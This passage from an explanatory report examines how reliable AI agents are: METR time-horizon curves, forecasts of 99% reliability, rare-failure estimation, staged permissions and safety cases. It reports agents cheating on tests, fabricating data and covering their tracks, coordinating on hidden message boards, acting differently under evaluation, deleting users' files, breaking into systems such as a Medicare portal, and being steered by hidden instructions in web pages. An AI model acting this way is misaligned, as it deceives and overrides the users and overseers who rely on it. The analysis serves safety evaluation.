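| Vaid | 2% to 94% of agents cheated, depending on the setting | Cheating to pass an automated check |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they measure different kinds of failure. The 92% reliability figure applies only to programming, where the remaining 8% are ordinary failures that a test catches, while a single cheat among Gray Swan's 0.8% could involve deleting another team's file.

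None of the tests is nearly large enough to measure 99.9% reliability. This matters mainly for deletions and other rare disasters, which small tests will usually miss. A small test can still show that an agent with frequent ordinary failures falls short, since one that fails five times in 63 runs clearly isn't 99.9% reliable.

The main obstacle to showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs is designing a useful test. It would need thousands of different tasks that resemble real work, and a way of checking for damage that is itself wrong less than once in 1,000 runs. Running the agents would cost relatively little. Kryukov and Petrov paid $75 for Fable's 63 runs, so 3,000 runs, which would be enough if none failed, would cost about $3,600. But repeating their 21 tasks 143 times each would mostly show how Fable behaves on those 21 tasks.

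## How long a task can an agent finish 99% of the time?

The best agents can now finish computer tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, but only about half the time. Nobody knows how long a task they can finish 99% of the time. For an agent that succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks, plausible answers range from a few seconds to about ten minutes, and we can't tell from the data which is right. This uncertainty can shift the forecast date for reliable agents by more than a year.

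### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which it expects an agent to succeed at a stated rate. Length means how long a skilled person would take, and the agent is often several times faster. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses estimates for the rest. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

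Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

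At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.59. The formula then gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish this number, and there are good reasons not to believe it.

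A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So GPT-5 was partly like agent A, which fails at random, and partly like agent B, which fails on the same tasks every time. If an employer could tell in advance which tasks were in the successful third, GPT-5 might be very reliable on two-hour tasks. (It might also not be. An agent that succeeds only 61% of the time would still get six out of six on about one task in 20.)

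### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR was running out of difficult tasks. It had about 230, none of which took a person more than 30 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

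On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had estimated from the older tasks. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

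The models did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are hard to place on a time-horizon curve, because the models don't yet seem able to design a useful evaluation, however long or short the task.

Agents may have much shorter horizons on real work, even when it is technical. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their own researchers' use of agents. Extrapolating from METR's data gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrink to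 33-fold and 41-fold when he matches the models more closely.

OpenAI's October success rates (46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight) point to a similar answer. Fitting a curve like METR's to those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Some of the researchers' tasks may be impossible or badly explained, which would lower the success rates regardless of the agent's skill. But so are some of the tasks agents would be given in most offices, so these figures seem a better guide to unsupervised work than METR's.

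### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. That seems too generous. If a check costs $20, as in the earlier example, skipping review at 80% reliability is worthwhile only if a failure costs about $100 or less.

A 99% horizon would be more useful, but METR says measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take 299 runs without a failure, all on tasks of about the same length. A full METR evaluation has only about 1,000 runs, on tasks that range from one second to more than a day.

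The extra tasks would also need to be very short. METR says that short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get. A few faulty scoring programs could also ruin an estimate of the 99% horizon, though they would hardly change the 50% estimate.

METR's last reason is that a 99% horizon would depend heavily on choices about method, and above all on the curve.

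### How the curve decides the answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed the simplest curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute is again a minute of human work. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

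The constant hazard rate is the compounding formula p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the horizon at p equal to

h · ln(1/p) / ln 2.

The length of task an agent can finish 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can finish 50% of the time. At 99% reliability, the length falls to 1/69 of the 50% figure, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides it by ten.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. The horizon at p becomes

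h · (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the agent is most likely to fail early. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found k to be significantly below 1 for every model and usually around 0.6.

To see how much this matters, consider an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. (This is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model.)

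| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard rate | Horizon with a Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds |

The task lengths given by the curves differ by a factor of two at 80% success and 17 at 99%. At 99.9%, the Weibull curve gives a length shorter than any task in METR's suite, so that estimate is close to meaningless.

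A declining hazard rate makes an agent worse at short tasks but better at very long ones. On a task of 120 hours, ten times its 50% horizon, this agent would succeed 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard rate and 6% of the time with the Weibull curve. A 6% success rate would be very useful to someone who needs only one success and can check results easily. The gap between peak capability and reliability is therefore wider than Ord's first model suggested.

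METR records only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so the declining hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show that an agent can be left alone once it has worked for an hour without trouble. Ord had pointed out that a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. Averaged over all tasks, it has a 28% chance of failing in the first hour. If it gets through five hours, its chance of failing in the sixth is only 9%, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks.

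METR's log-logistic curve is a third candidate, and Ord says it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. In Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he accepts that the data aren't enough to tell which is right and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

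The factor of 20 isn't fixed, as METR's March note shows. The note fits several curves to the results of Opus 4.6 and reports their 50% and 80% horizons. Extending each curve to 99% gives the last column here:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, with a slope for each model | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Log-logistic, with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
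| Log-logistic, with at least 0.5% failures on every task | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 8 seconds |

The Weibull horizon here is less than half the log-logistic horizon with its own slope, rather than a twentieth of it. More importantly, the 50% horizons differ by a factor of only 1.4, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 16, even though the curves describe the same runs of the same model.

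METR tested the curves by leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting their results. The log-logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, which is a reason to prefer the 2-minute estimate to the 19-second one. But a curve's score on this test depends mostly on its accuracy where METR has plenty of data, and METR has the least data in the tail.

A 99% horizon for a varied set of unfamiliar tasks partly measures how varied the tasks are, so these numbers don't show that Opus 4.6 can't be trusted with a five-minute job. Hamilton's curve for people has an even lower k, of about 0.37, and Ord estimated that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Together those figures give people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. People reliably do tasks longer than that, at least when the work is familiar and somebody has explained it properly.

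### What reliability does to forecast dates

Forecasters often use the trend in 50% horizons to predict when agents will be able to do tasks of a given length. Requiring a higher success rate makes that date later. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is 3.6 months for each doubling between the horizon at the higher success rate and the 50% horizon. With a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon, so requiring 99% success adds 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. With the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the ratio is about 1,160, and the delay is 10.2 doublings, or 37 months.

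| Success rate required | Delay after 50%, constant hazard rate | Delay after 50%, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 12 months under the constant hazard rate and about 20 months under the Weibull. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", except that here the equal steps follow from assuming steady exponential growth.

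Suppose agents reached a 50% success rate on week-long tasks in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. They would reach 99% on the same tasks in July 2028 with a constant hazard rate, or October 2029 with the Weibull curve. For a project that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, the 50% date would be around May 2028. The 99% date would be March 2030 with a constant hazard rate, or June 2031 with the Weibull curve. A forecaster who predicts that AI will do year-long projects by 2028 and one who predicts 2031 might agree about the technology but have different success rates in mind.

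The delays are proportional to the doubling time. When Ord wrote in 2025, METR's estimate of the doubling time was seven months, and he concluded that 99% reliability would come about four years after 50%. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the delays would be about 43 and 71 months.

Errors in the human times matter less than the choice between the two curves in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the 99% date by a little over four months. Switching from one curve to the other moves it by 15 months.

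One error could affect the trend itself. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The difficulty of doubling an agent's time horizon may also depend on how long the horizon already is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AIs than two-minute ones, although difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this also holds at high success rates, an agent that became 99% reliable on two-minute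 tasks would soon be almost as reliable on half-hour ones. The 99% horizon might then stay very short for years and suddenly jump, and extrapolations from its slow early growth would miss the jump.

### Do the horizons grow together?

The dates above assume that horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. METR expects this to be roughly true because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in its original study. Ord showed that parallel growth would mean better models cut the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task. Hamilton's results fit this, because k stayed near 0.6 as models improved.

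Individual models fit it less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown 12-fold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, so their ratio went from about 4 to about 10. This comparison is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between and both confidence intervals are wide. But if the difference is real, the 50% horizon was doubling in a little over three months, while the 80% horizon took more than five months to double.

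If the 99% horizon doubles only every five months, the delay between reaching 50% and 99% reliability on a task rises from 22 months to 31 with a constant hazard rate, and from 37 to 51 with the Weibull. The delay would also be greater for longer tasks, because the 99% horizon would fall further behind the 50% horizon every year.

METR's March note suggests that much of the difference could come from how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. The log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on these tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance is ten times the penalty for one that it gave a 50% chance. These penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks and raises it at very long task lengths,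 where METR had no tasks that could correct the estimate.

METR checked this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were at least as good on every task. The model's failures on easy tasks had been raising its 50% horizon, which is the headline figure.

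Extending the edited curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes, up from 19 seconds before the edits. That is still clearly too short, because the edited data contain no failures below 15 minutes.

Errors in the estimated human times can also make an agent appear to fail easy tasks, as when it fails a 40-minute task that was labeled as taking 10. METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. It thinks these errors make its 80% horizons too short, perhaps by around 20%, and the effect on a 99% horizon would presumably be greater.

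Using one slope for all models removes most of the divergence, but it can't show that the horizons grow together, because a shared slope forces them to. It also predicted the omitted tasks successfully, which is some evidence that models' slopes don't differ much. I would therefore be surprised if the fivefold and 12-fold figures were accurate for the past year, though I can't rule them out.

The bigger doubt is whether failures on easy tasks will become rarer. One of METR's curves assumes that a model fails at least 0.5% of the time on every task, however short. METR based this loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. An agent with that minimum failure rate has no 99.9% horizon, even if its 50% horizon grows from a week to a year, because it fails even the shortest tasks more than 0.1% of the time. Developers would have to lower the minimum failure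 rate to get a 99.9% horizon, and the trend in 50% horizons doesn't show how quickly they will.

### How cheating changes the horizon

All of these calculations assume that METR can tell whether an agent succeeded. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

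METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

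Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to a customer. But it makes a 99% success rate much harder to reach. In Gray Swan's scenarios, even the model that cheated least did so in 0.8% of runs. If it cheated that often in ordinary work, it could fail without cheating on only about one task in 500 and still succeed 99% of the time. Shorter tasks would help only if they also gave the model less reason to cheat.

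## What evidence would justify letting an agent work unsupervised?

A long clean record can justify letting an agent work unsupervised when its mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. It is much weaker evidence about severe, irreversible mistakes, because a long enough record would require either testing the agent for longer than most models stay in use or letting it work unsupervised before the evidence is in. For those mistakes, the best evidence is usually that the agent can't make them, or that someone can reverse its actions before the harm becomes permanent.

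### When does a clean record predict the future?

The rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about 3/n after n clean trials, applies to future work only under four conditions:

1. The system stays the same after the test.
2. The tests match the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use.
3. The trials are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely.
4. Testers notice every failure.

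Driverless cars don't fully meet these conditions, and AI agents are further from meeting them.

An agent's model, tools and standing instructions can all change within a few months, as can the websites it visits. Waymo also changes its software, but its cars keep doing the same job on mostly the same streets. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. The rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation during a deployment.

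The second condition is easier to meet for cars because driving is a narrow job, and Waymo adds cities and types of road gradually. But people ask agents to do almost anything, in any words they like. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

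Hostile inputs make the mismatch worse. Hardly anyone tries to make a robotaxi crash, but people who want an agent's passwords or money can hide instructions for it in web pages and emails. Suppose an agent fails on one in a million ordinary tasks, but on one in 100 tasks that contain hidden instructions. If one task in 10,000 contains them, the overall failure rate is about two in a million. If attackers find that the instructions work and put them in one task in 100, the failure rate rises about 50-fold, to about one in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

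Test runs are not always independent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on math word problems with interchangeable details and found that a small set of inputs consistently caused a disproportionate share of the failures. If an agent's failures depend mostly on the task, running 10,000 tasks 300 times each gives 3 million runs but only about 10,000 useful trials. With no failures, those trials would rule out failure rates above about one in 3,300, rather than the one in a million that 3 million independent trials would support.

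Copies of an agent also share its flaws. If an agent runs a million tasks a day and fails on an average of one in a million, independent failures would occur about once a day. But the same average could come from a single flaw that appears only when a particular online service breaks down. If that happens about once in 1,000 days and causes 1,000 failures at once, a three-day test would have a 99.7% chance of recording no failures. Waymo's cars also share software, but each car mostly encounters different traffic, whereas thousands of agents can depend on one website.

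Agents can help each other fail, as they did in Vaid's experiments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in spring 2026 a group of OpenAI's models set up a message board where they swapped ideas for cheating on cybersecurity tests, and that staff didn't notice for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a hijacked wiki in much the same way.

### Noticing the failures

A made-up figure in a report is easier to miss than a car crash. If checkers notice only a share d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If they notice half, testers need twice as many clean trials to establish the same limit. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many the checkers find, but this gives little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

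Agents sometimes make d smaller by hiding what they did. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training. One model couldn't find the earnings data it was looking for, so it fabricated some. Others left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. Having an AI check the work doesn't fully solve the problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which a model got around a website's access controls and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct.

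Ordinary users aren't a dependable check either. OpenAI looks for misbehavior by having AI judges examine conversations in which users seem to become unhappy. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for models. This makes user unhappiness useful for choosing which conversations to review, but it can miss false answers that users believe, since those users have no reason to become unhappy.

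An agent may also behave better in a test than in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, and mislabeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

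Recognizing a test doesn't mean behaving differently in it, and these results came from asking the model directly. But in tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned, without being asked, that it was being evaluated in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, cutting their emissions when their software detected an official one. Engineers had to program the cars to do this, whereas a language model can do it without being programmed to.

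### Three million clean tasks

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent permanently destroys customers' data less than once in a million tasks. Even if all four conditions hold, it needs about 3 million tasks without such a failure. How long this takes depends on how widely people use the agent:

| Tasks per day | Time to complete 3 million | Severe failures per day if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
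|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 300 days | 1 |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 million | 3 days | 100 |

At 10,000 tasks a day, the test would outlast several models. If the company replaces its model every two months, each version completes only about 600,000 tasks, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 200,000. The company could combine the versions' results, but it would have to argue that the newest version is at least as safe as the old ones.

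A large developer could finish the test in three days, but the tasks would belong to real customers, who would bear the risk before anyone knew how large it was. If the agent destroyed customers' data 100 times as often as the company hoped, the first loss would come after about 15 minutes on average. A company that noticed immediately could stop the agent then, but if it took a week to notice, about 700 customers would have lost data.

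Waymo took a similar risk with its passengers, but having to buy and equip each car limited how fast it could expand. A software company has no such physical limit and can go from a few testers to a million tasks a day almost overnight. At that scale, an agent that passed its test with a failure rate exactly at the limit would still destroy one customer's data every day.

Developers can run the 3 million tasks in a simulation instead. This protects customers but makes the second condition harder to meet, because failures in the simulation have to match failures on real tasks.

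### Forecasting failures from small samples

Several research groups have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. An early paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) across a set of artificial prompts. This is far from predicting whether an agent would delete a database, but it showed that researchers could study rare failures by estimating their probability as well as by searching for examples.

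Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, took a more ambitious approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply on one attempt in 10,000. So they estimated the chance of a bad answer for each request, instead of recording only whether one answer was bad. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chances, and these grow predictably as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the chance of a bad answer to the riskiest of n requests, their method assumes that for large n

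−log Q(n) = C · n^(−b),

where C and b are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and 1.69 for 100,000. A developer could therefore estimate, from a test in which no answer was bad, that the riskiest of 100,000 requests would get a bad answer about 2% of the time.

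Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and across all the sample sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

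A factor of ten in the failure rate is the difference between, for example, 99% and 99.9% reliability, so a forecast like this is more useful for warning that an agent is unsafe than for certifying that it is safe. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the "real" ones from the same source, and they didn't study what happens when users' requests change. Their tests of misaligned actions, such as seeking power, used multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real tools and hours to use them could behave quite differently.

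Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of a bad answer to a single request. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, then correct for the adjustment. Suppose the original gives a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would most likely give none, while the unsafe version would give about 50. If each of those answers was 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, the estimate is 50/500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, this method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct counting. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or outside auditor usually doesn't have.

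One harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer a request safely. In direct counts, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare bad behavior without access to a model's internals. The method divides the estimate into stages of increasingly bad behavior. If one prompt in ten leads to moderately bad behavior, one in ten of those leads to something worse, and the pattern continues for five stages, the worst behavior has a probability of one in 100,000, although no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The paper applies the method to wastefully long answers,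 using as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities refer to prompts generated by a formula, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in real use.

All of these methods can miss a failure with an unusual trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the failure won't happen.

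### A forecast that OpenAI checked

Williams and colleagues ran the most relevant test, because they compared their forecasts with what happened after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last response, and had the new model respond instead. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use.

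For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds that both methods could forecast. Across all kinds that changed this much, the forecasts were right 84% of the time.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption works well when little changes, but it fails when a model suddenly gets worse.

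So a developer can learn a lot about common misbehavior before release, but the method has the same problem as ordinary counting for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things. If the new model deletes a file that the old one left alone, the rest of the old record no longer applies. Letting the new model act on the real system would risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using the original code and records of past tool calls. A third model was then shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6%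 of the time, but with all the extra information this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. That is impressive, but it was for coding inside OpenAI, where the researchers could recover the exact state of the code. A company whose agent phones suppliers and books deliveries would have much less information for building a simulation.

### Starting with limited permissions

A company can also reduce the cost of failures before it knows how common they are. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If it can only move files to a folder that it has no permission to empty, a failure might cost $50 of someone's time, and the expected loss is at most 5 cents per task. If it can delete files permanently and each failure costs $100,000, the expected loss could be as high as $100 per task. The company would need about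 6 million tasks without a failure to bring that limit down to 5 cents through testing alone.

Extending an agent's permissions in stages is probably the most useful method for an ordinary business. The business can let the agent draft emails before letting it send them, and spend $100 before $10,000, while a person continues to approve anything irreversible. Each stage shows how the agent performs on real tasks, which is better evidence than a benchmark result.

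The digital bank Nubank adds a simulation before the first stage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank runs new versions of its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes. The simulations caught broken tool calls, among other problems. But the tools that change customers' records return artificial responses, so the simulation can't show what would have happened to a real account. Nubank tests the agents on live customers before it decides on deployment.

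The weakness of starting small is that each stage tests the agent only with the permissions it has at that stage. Six months of excellent draft payments don't show what an agent will do with the bank's password, because it couldn't send money to the wrong person while it was only drafting. Waymo had a similar problem when it moved from city streets to freeways.

Some companies and users skip the early stages. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, summarizes reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, although OpenAI had warned of such risks. Better permissions could have made many of these deletions reversible, whatever the model's failure rate. In its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns that monitoring can miss problems and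 advises developers to keep "human approval for consequential actions".

### Safety cases and insurance

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used them for decades. Their main advantage is that they combine evidence about different parts of a system, so nobody has to observe a very rare failure of the whole system.

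For example, a company might show with 3,000 clean tasks that its agent tries to delete important data less than once in 1,000 tasks. It could then show with 3,000 successful restorations that its backups fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, permanent loss happens less than once in a million tasks, and the company has shown this with 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together could be as low as 90%.)

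This argument holds only if the two failures are independent. An agent with the password to the backups could erase them along with the original data in the same mistaken cleanup. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several versions of a program, but here the company can do more about it by keeping the backups where no agent can reach them, which an engineer can check directly.

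A safety case can also leave out a route to failure that nobody thought of. In one incident in Fried and Sabin's report, models used an internal software repository as a message board. If a developer had argued in a safety case that the agents couldn't communicate because they had no messaging tools, the argument would have looked convincing but been wrong. It would be sensible to have someone who doesn't work for the developer look for flaws in the argument, but they could miss the same route.

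Insurers' judgments are another source of evidence, because insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk. If an insurer agrees to cover a $1 million loss for $2 per task, it presumably expects such losses on fewer than one task in 500,000. A refusal to insure an agent at any reasonable price would also be informative.

However, the insurer doesn't have better data than everyone else when an agent is new. Car insurers can look at claims over millions of miles, as Swiss Re did for Waymo, but a new agent has no claims history. One flaw could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, so the insurer may cap its payments or exclude the worst cases. The premium would then reflect only the losses the insurer still covers. Claims data also leave out failures that the people affected don't notice.

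### What OpenAI's incident reports show

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later set up a public page of incidents, which by October 16 described 19 cases in which agents had ignored instructions or taken unauthorized actions. Most happened in May or June, according to Forlini, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

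In one case, in June, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026), OpenAI said the model had reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

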